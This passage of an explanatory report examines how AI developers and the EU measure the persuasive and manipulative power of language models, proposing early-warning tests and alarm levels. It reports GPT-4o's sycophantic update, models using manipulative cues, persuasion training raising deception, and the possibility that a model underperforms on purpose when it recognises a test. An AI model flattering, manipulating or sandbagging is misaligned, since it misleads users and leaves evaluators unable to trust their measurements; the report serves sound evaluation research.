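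Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the company seemed to be making a mistake by relaxing its standards just as models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments, even if it was not for the average user.

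OpenAI's argument has some merit, because most of the effect of a political conversation fades within months and people have time to argue back, whereas nobody can undo the release of a virus. But people can make irreversible decisions while the effect lasts. OpenAI's measures also restrict how customers use a model but don't test what it can do. A company that bans political campaigning without measuring persuasion can't tell how much harm the ban prevents.

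Google DeepMind considered the same features of the risk and reached a different decision. It expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself. It treats this as a reason not to demand the most expensive protection against theft of the model, but its framework still requires the company to test for the ability. This seems the better decision, since a slow harm gives a company time to respond only if it is watching.

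Ten days after OpenAI changed its framework, it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The old persuasion test would probably not have caught the problem, because its raters compared arguments and would not have seen a chatbot agreeing with a troubled user for hours. Keeping the persuasion category would have helped only if OpenAI had developed better tests for it.

### What other developers and the European Union do

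Anthropic also left persuasion out of the formal thresholds in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought that researchers did not yet understand the ability well enough for it to make commitments. In an experiment it ran that April, people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading a short argument. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then its best model, did about as well as arguments written by people. Asking readers about their own views was better than asking raters to judge an argument, but the readers still did not converse with the model.

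xAI, the company behind the Grok models, does include the subject. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three abilities that could be used for good or ill, along with hacking and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four systemic risks. One is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all signed that chapter in 2025. OpenAI thus agreed to assess manipulation a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework.

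The code doesn't set a limit on how persuasive a model may be. Each company defines its own risk levels and explains why it considers them acceptable, so two companies could measure the same effect and reach opposite conclusions.

The AI Act bans some manipulation, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically cause such harm in an experiment. They measure small harms instead, partly as a sign of larger ones and partly because small harms to many people may add up. It is still unknown whether someone who gives up a pound after talking to a chatbot would also give up their savings.

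### What each kind of test misses

Only experiments with real people can show whether anyone changed their mind, but they are slow and expensive, and they leave out much of what people fear most. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, and did not study companionship, romance or mental health, where case reports suggest that a chatbot's influence can be greatest. Their participants interacted with the AI only once. Their method also covers only an AI that talks to its target directly, so it misses the harm an AI could do by helping someone write a thousand misleading posts.

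Some developers use another language model as the listener instead of a person, which lets them give the persuader instructions that would be unethical with a human listener. Google DeepMind did this when it tested how often a model uses manipulative cues. The simulated listeners varied in knowledge and resistance to persuasion.

The tested model used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated people as with real ones. With the cue instruction, 64.5% of its replies to simulated people contained a manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. With only a hidden goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The cue instruction produced more manipulation than the hidden goal in both groups, so a simulation may be good enough to show which instructions make a model more manipulative. But a developer who relied on the simulated rates would overestimate how often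 real users met such tactics.

Simulated listeners are an even less reliable measure of success. Moore and colleagues found that the ranking of leading models by persuasiveness changed with the design of the simulation. Evaluators can therefore use these tests to flag a model for a human trial, but not to conclude that a trial is unnecessary.

Willingness tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, gives a model a position to argue, has a second model play the listener and has a third judge whether each message is an attempt to persuade. In August 2025, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. They tried less often when the position was plainly harmful, but none of them refused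 consistently. When FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models, GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had got worse.

This is the safest way to study extreme causes, because no human reads the arguments. It also tests something developers can change fairly quickly, as the improvement in GPT and Claude suggests. But a model that refuses may still be very persuasive, and someone who steals it or finds a way around its training gets the full ability.

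Willingness can also distort the result of a human trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model argues for a harmful view in 40% of conversations and refuses in the rest. If it moves people by 15 points when it tries and not at all when it refuses, the average in a trial would be 6 points. An update that made the model refuse less often could raise this average to as much as 15 without making the model more persuasive. A second model that always tried and moved people by 6 points would get the same score as the first, but the first would be much more dangerous if someone removed its refusals. To tell the two apart, a developer has to report how often the model tried and how far it moved people when it did.

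## Which measurements could give early warning

Before releasing a model, developers mostly check whether it is already dangerously persuasive. An earlier warning would be more useful because they would still have time to build safeguards.

### What makes a warning sign useful

A good warning sign changes before the danger arrives, tracks the ability people fear, is hard to game and is practical to measure on every new model. These requirements conflict. A long trial with ordinary users most closely resembles the real danger, but it takes months, and by then millions of people may be using the model. Counting manipulative phrases takes almost no time, but the counts didn't reliably predict successful persuasion in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

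A developer can game a measurement without bad intent. If it always tests the same ten topics, engineers who try to lower the score may make the model cautious only on those topics. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the topics secret and drawing new ones for each test. No measurement meets all four requirements, so evaluators would need several.

### The average effect from one model to the next

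The simplest candidate is the average persuasive effect, measured again on each new model. Published values show no clear rise since late 2025, but they are weak evidence about whether models have improved because the experiments differed. The models in the first two experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues moved people by about 14 points on British policy questions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, moved people by 12.6 points in July 2026. That experiment had no control conversation, allowed at most six exchanges, and used 60 issues on which earlier models had been especially persuasive.

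Chen and colleagues provide a better comparison. They repeated their August 2025 experiment in November with 6,157 new participants and the same two issues. They used newer models from three of the four companies and tested Grok 4 both times. The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, in percentage points relative to a control group. The August figures are simple averages of the results for the two issues.

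| August model | Effect | Lead over Grok 4 | November model | Effect | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 3.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.4 | −0.4 | GPT-5 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.5 | 1.7 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4 | 15.8 | – | Grok 4 | 11.8 | – |

Grok 4's effect fell by 4 points, although it was apparently the same model, probably because the design changed. In November the chatbots always argued against the person's existing view, and they argued for both sides of each issue. The raw effects may therefore make it look as if models stopped improving or got worse when they didn't. Compared with Grok 4, the other companies' models gained between 1.2 and 4.2 points, but each gain has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so chance could explain them.

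An evaluator who compares raw scores from different experiments could miss an improvement or see one that isn't there. Testing the same older model in every experiment reduces this risk and makes a series of small improvements easier to notice.

Measuring general ability is a poor substitute for measuring persuasion directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which more capable models were better at changing people's opinions on nine controversial topics. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in November, even though it had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. That was about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

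### The gain from deliberate training

Evaluators could also train a copy of a model to persuade, then compare how well the copy and the original persuade real people. This would estimate how persuasive a determined developer or thief could make a model that seems harmless, and could give a warning before one of them does it.

In the levers study, a reward model added at most 0.8 points to companies' finished models, but that result dates from spring 2025, and training methods have since advanced. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a persuader against a simulated listener. After each message, a program measures how the listener's beliefs changed, using the scores that the underlying language model gives to possible answers. The persuader can then learn which message worked, not just whether the whole conversation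 did.

A small gain with real people is only weak reassurance, because the evaluators may have trained the model badly. The test also creates a more persuasive model, which they would have to protect from theft.

Deceptive tactics are not a dependable sign that a model has been trained to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs made misaligned behaviour, including deception, much more common. But giving the model explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that took its tactics into account could improve both its behaviour and its persuasiveness. A model could therefore become much more persuasive while its tactics appeared to improve.

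### Equal speed and equal length

AI tied with coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and message length. Repeating this test on new models would be especially informative because neither side can win by sending more text. If a future model beat the debaters under these conditions, its lead would have to come from another skill, such as predicting which argument will appeal to a particular person. A model's choice of words may have much more room to improve than its volume of text, which can't grow much within one conversation.

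The 2026 test did not perfectly match how much the AI and the coached debaters wrote. The AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280, because the AI's conversations had more exchanges. If an AI leads by a point or two in a future test, the lead might come from extra words unless evaluators also match the total word count.

The subject also affects how worrying an AI's lead over human persuaders is. In the *Just the Facts* (2026) experiment, an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. Telling it to be as brief as possible while still persuasive roughly halved the length of its replies but did not detectably weaken their effect. A lead at human speed on such a subject might show only that the AI knows the best refutation. The same lead would be more worrying on policy questions with good arguments on both sides.

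Evaluators could compare each new model with an older one under the same limits, and bring in human experts, such as champion debaters, only when the new model does clearly better.

### Firm opponents and the weakest topic

Evaluators should also look separately at the people and topics that are hardest to move.

The November experiment by Chen and colleagues gives useful figures for opponents because it subtracts the change in a control group. Chatbots arguing for a policy increased the share of its opponents who supported it by 16.9 percentage points with Grok 4 to 26.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they argued against a policy to its supporters, the effect was only 7.9 to 11.9 points. The 48% conversion rate from the British experiments is not comparable because it does not subtract the change in a control group.

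Even the net figures could mislead, because they include everyone who disagreed, even slightly. Evaluators could define firm opponents as people who rate a proposal below 20 out of 100 on two separate days. Counting only them would exclude most people whose first answer was careless, which would remove much of the apparent conversion.

Across ten British issues, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The debaters chose those issues because they expected to argue them most persuasively, so the list probably leaves out the hardest ones. A better list would include views that most people find absurd.

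The lowest of several estimates also tends to be too low by chance. Suppose the true effect is 14 points on each of ten topics, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. The lowest estimate will average about 11.7 points. If evaluators collect more data for a later model, its lowest estimate will rise even if the model is no more persuasive. They should therefore test the weakest topics again with new participants before drawing conclusions.

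### After months, after a warning and in ordinary use

About 14% of AI's effect on policy attitudes, or 1.9 points, remained after 5 to 10 months. If this share rose sharply, the effects of repeated conversations could build on each other. But the developer may have replaced the model by the time the result arrives, and such a small effect is expensive to track. Detecting a doubling to 3.8 points would take about 1,740 people per model at the follow-up, so evaluators would have to start with about 2,500 if 69% returned, as in the British experiments. A follow-up after one month would be a reasonable compromise.

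Testing AI persuasion on people who have been warned about it would show whether warnings still protect them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The researchers warned some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue made no further detectable difference.

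*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a similar reduction. GPT-5.6 Terra's effect fell from 12.6 to 6.3 points when people saw its instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. A label saying only that the content was AI-generated did not reduce the effect, probably because 98–99% of people already knew they were talking to an AI. These experiments used three different models, so a reduction of about half is a useful baseline for political topics. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, announcing the intention to persuade did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs. The evidence in those conversations mostly supported the AI's position, so people may have had less reason to resist.

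A second adviser might protect people better than a warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) comes closest to testing this, with an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People who saw these notes moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 for people who did not. A model that stayed persuasive despite such help would be alarming. However, people may learn to ignore warnings they see often, which would make every model look better at overcoming them. Including an older model in the same experiment would again help to show whether the newer model was more persuasive or people were ignoring the warnings.

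In Kalla's eight-week trial, the covert effect in ordinary use was 0.034 standard deviations. A low figure can mislead if the chosen topic seldom came up, and such a trial is too slow to run on each new model. It may work best as an occasional check on whether the faster tests measure the right thing.

### Possible alarm levels

None of these studies sets a level at which a developer should act, so the levels in the table are proposals. They are well below super-persuasion because a warning that came only at that point would be useless.

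| Measurement | Proposed alarm level | Route to super-persuasion it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 5 points above a fixed older model | Both |
| Gain from persuasion training | 3 points on a leading model | Training |
| Lead at human speed and length | 2 points over coached experts | Separate skills |
| Firm opponents converted, net of control | 20% | Both |
| Weakest topic on a secret list | An effect of 10 points | Both |
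| Effect remaining after six months | Half | Both |
| Effect on forewarned people | Three-quarters of the effect on others | Separate skills |
| Covert effect over eight weeks | 0.1 standard deviations | Training, including accidental training |

If a developer deliberately trained a model to persuade, the gain from training would probably change first. The average effect might then rise suddenly without a similar rise in general ability. The covert effect is more relevant if a model learns to persuade by accident, for example through training on users' approval.

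If persuasion instead grows out of separate skills, the test at human speed should be the most informative. If a model became more persuasive at its normal speed but not at human speed, that would suggest it was merely supplying more text. If it became more persuasive at both speeds, it would probably be choosing its arguments better. Testing models with and without memory of earlier conversations would help identify which skill was responsible.

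### How many people a test needs

Small improvements are hard to detect because people vary so much. Suppose evaluators want to compare two models, and final ratings have a residual standard deviation of 20 points. This is the spread that remains after the analysis allows for people's initial ratings. They use 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The number of people needed for each model is approximately

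*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × 20<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup>

where *d* is the difference in points, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. A 2-point difference requires about 1,570 people per model. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so a 1-point difference requires about 6,300. With a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the levers study, a 2-point difference requires only about 880.

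*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* collected data from 1,500 people in six days. At that rate, the two-model comparison would take about two weeks to detect a 2-point difference and seven weeks to detect a 1-point difference. Paying participants £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost about £12,600 for the shorter study or £50,000 for the longer one. A large developer can easily afford either, but seven weeks is long compared with the time between model releases. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

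Larger changes take far fewer people to detect. A test with about 510 people per model would probably have detected GPT-4o's 3.5-point improvement within a week. Detecting a 5-point improvement, the proposed alarm level, would take only about 250 people per model. A developer could run a small test on every version and large tests only for major releases.

Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a new model is no more persuasive than the old one and evaluators make eight independent comparisons, there is an 18% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant increase by luck. Evaluators should repeat any surprising result with new participants before treating it as an alarm.

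### Cheaper substitutes

Persuasion tests on simulated people, counts of factual claims and ratings by another language model can all give results within hours. Evaluators would have to check each measure against results from real people before relying on it.

The check could use models whose effects on people are already known. For example, a substitute that failed to detect the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o would be unreliable for detecting the next such change. Evaluators would have to repeat the check as models improved, because a new model may exploit weaknesses in the substitute that older models did not.

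Experiments with paid volunteers are a proxy for persuasion in the real world. Tadepalli points out that persuasion is one of the few hard-to-score abilities for which people can compare test results with real events. Evaluators could occasionally run a laboratory experiment and a field trial with the same model, topic and outcome. If the field effect grew closer to the laboratory effect, that would be a warning even if the laboratory effect had not changed.

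### What could prevent a warning

Research on AI persuasion lags behind the models. Linch writes that it is hard to know how persuasive AI is now, or even how persuasive it was three months ago, and that people understand this ability much less well than AI's skill at hacking or mathematics. Chen and colleagues had to run their second experiment because new models appeared shortly after they launched the first. The best way to reduce the delay is to prepare experiments in advance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reused topics and procedures from the levers study. Its data collection ended on 31 July 2026, and the paper is dated 13 August. A developer could start even earlier, because it has the model before the public does.

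Ethics rules keep evaluators from testing the most harmful kinds of persuasion, but evaluators can learn part of what they are missing by raising the stakes within safe limits. For instance, they could offer people bonuses of £1, £5 and £20 and measure how quickly the AI's effect on donations shrinks as the bonus grows. If the effect hardly shrank, they would have more reason to worry that an AI could persuade people to part with their savings. They would still have to guess what happens at stakes beyond the tested range, but with better evidence than a single £1 experiment provides.

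A model may also do worse in a test than it could, sometimes because of the instructions evaluators give it. In November 2025, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points when Chen and colleagues told it only to persuade, but 11.0 when they told it to use information. An evaluator who tried only the second instruction would have measured about half of the ability. Evaluators can address this by trying several instructions, then testing the best one again on new people.

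It is hard to rule out that a model is underperforming on purpose. A model might recognise that it is being tested, because few ordinary users tell it to change a stranger's mind about housing policy. Evaluators can easily count refusals, but a model that argues badly on purpose looks like one that can't argue well. As a partial check, they could train a copy of the model on conversations that changed people's minds. If very little training made the copy much more persuasive, the original might have been holding back, or it might be unusually easy to make persuasive, and either would justify an alarm. Evaluators could also hide test instructions among ordinary work, such as drafting a campaign's replies to voters, and then show the replies to consenting participants.

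Finally, the ability might jump between one test and the next. Some apparent jumps come from the choice of measurement. Suppose firm opponents start at 10 on a 100-point scale, and a model shifts their views by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the average shift is 14 points, about 4% of the opponents cross the midpoint, compared with 9% at 20 points and 25% at 30. The share who cross, or conversion rate, stays low and then climbs steeply, while the average shift rises steadily. Evaluators who report the average shift as well as the conversion rate would see the change coming sooner.

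That doesn't help if the average itself jumps, as it might after a developer adopts a new training method or gives a model long-term memory of its users. The best protection then is to test again after every such change, even if the model keeps its name, and to release the change to a small group first.
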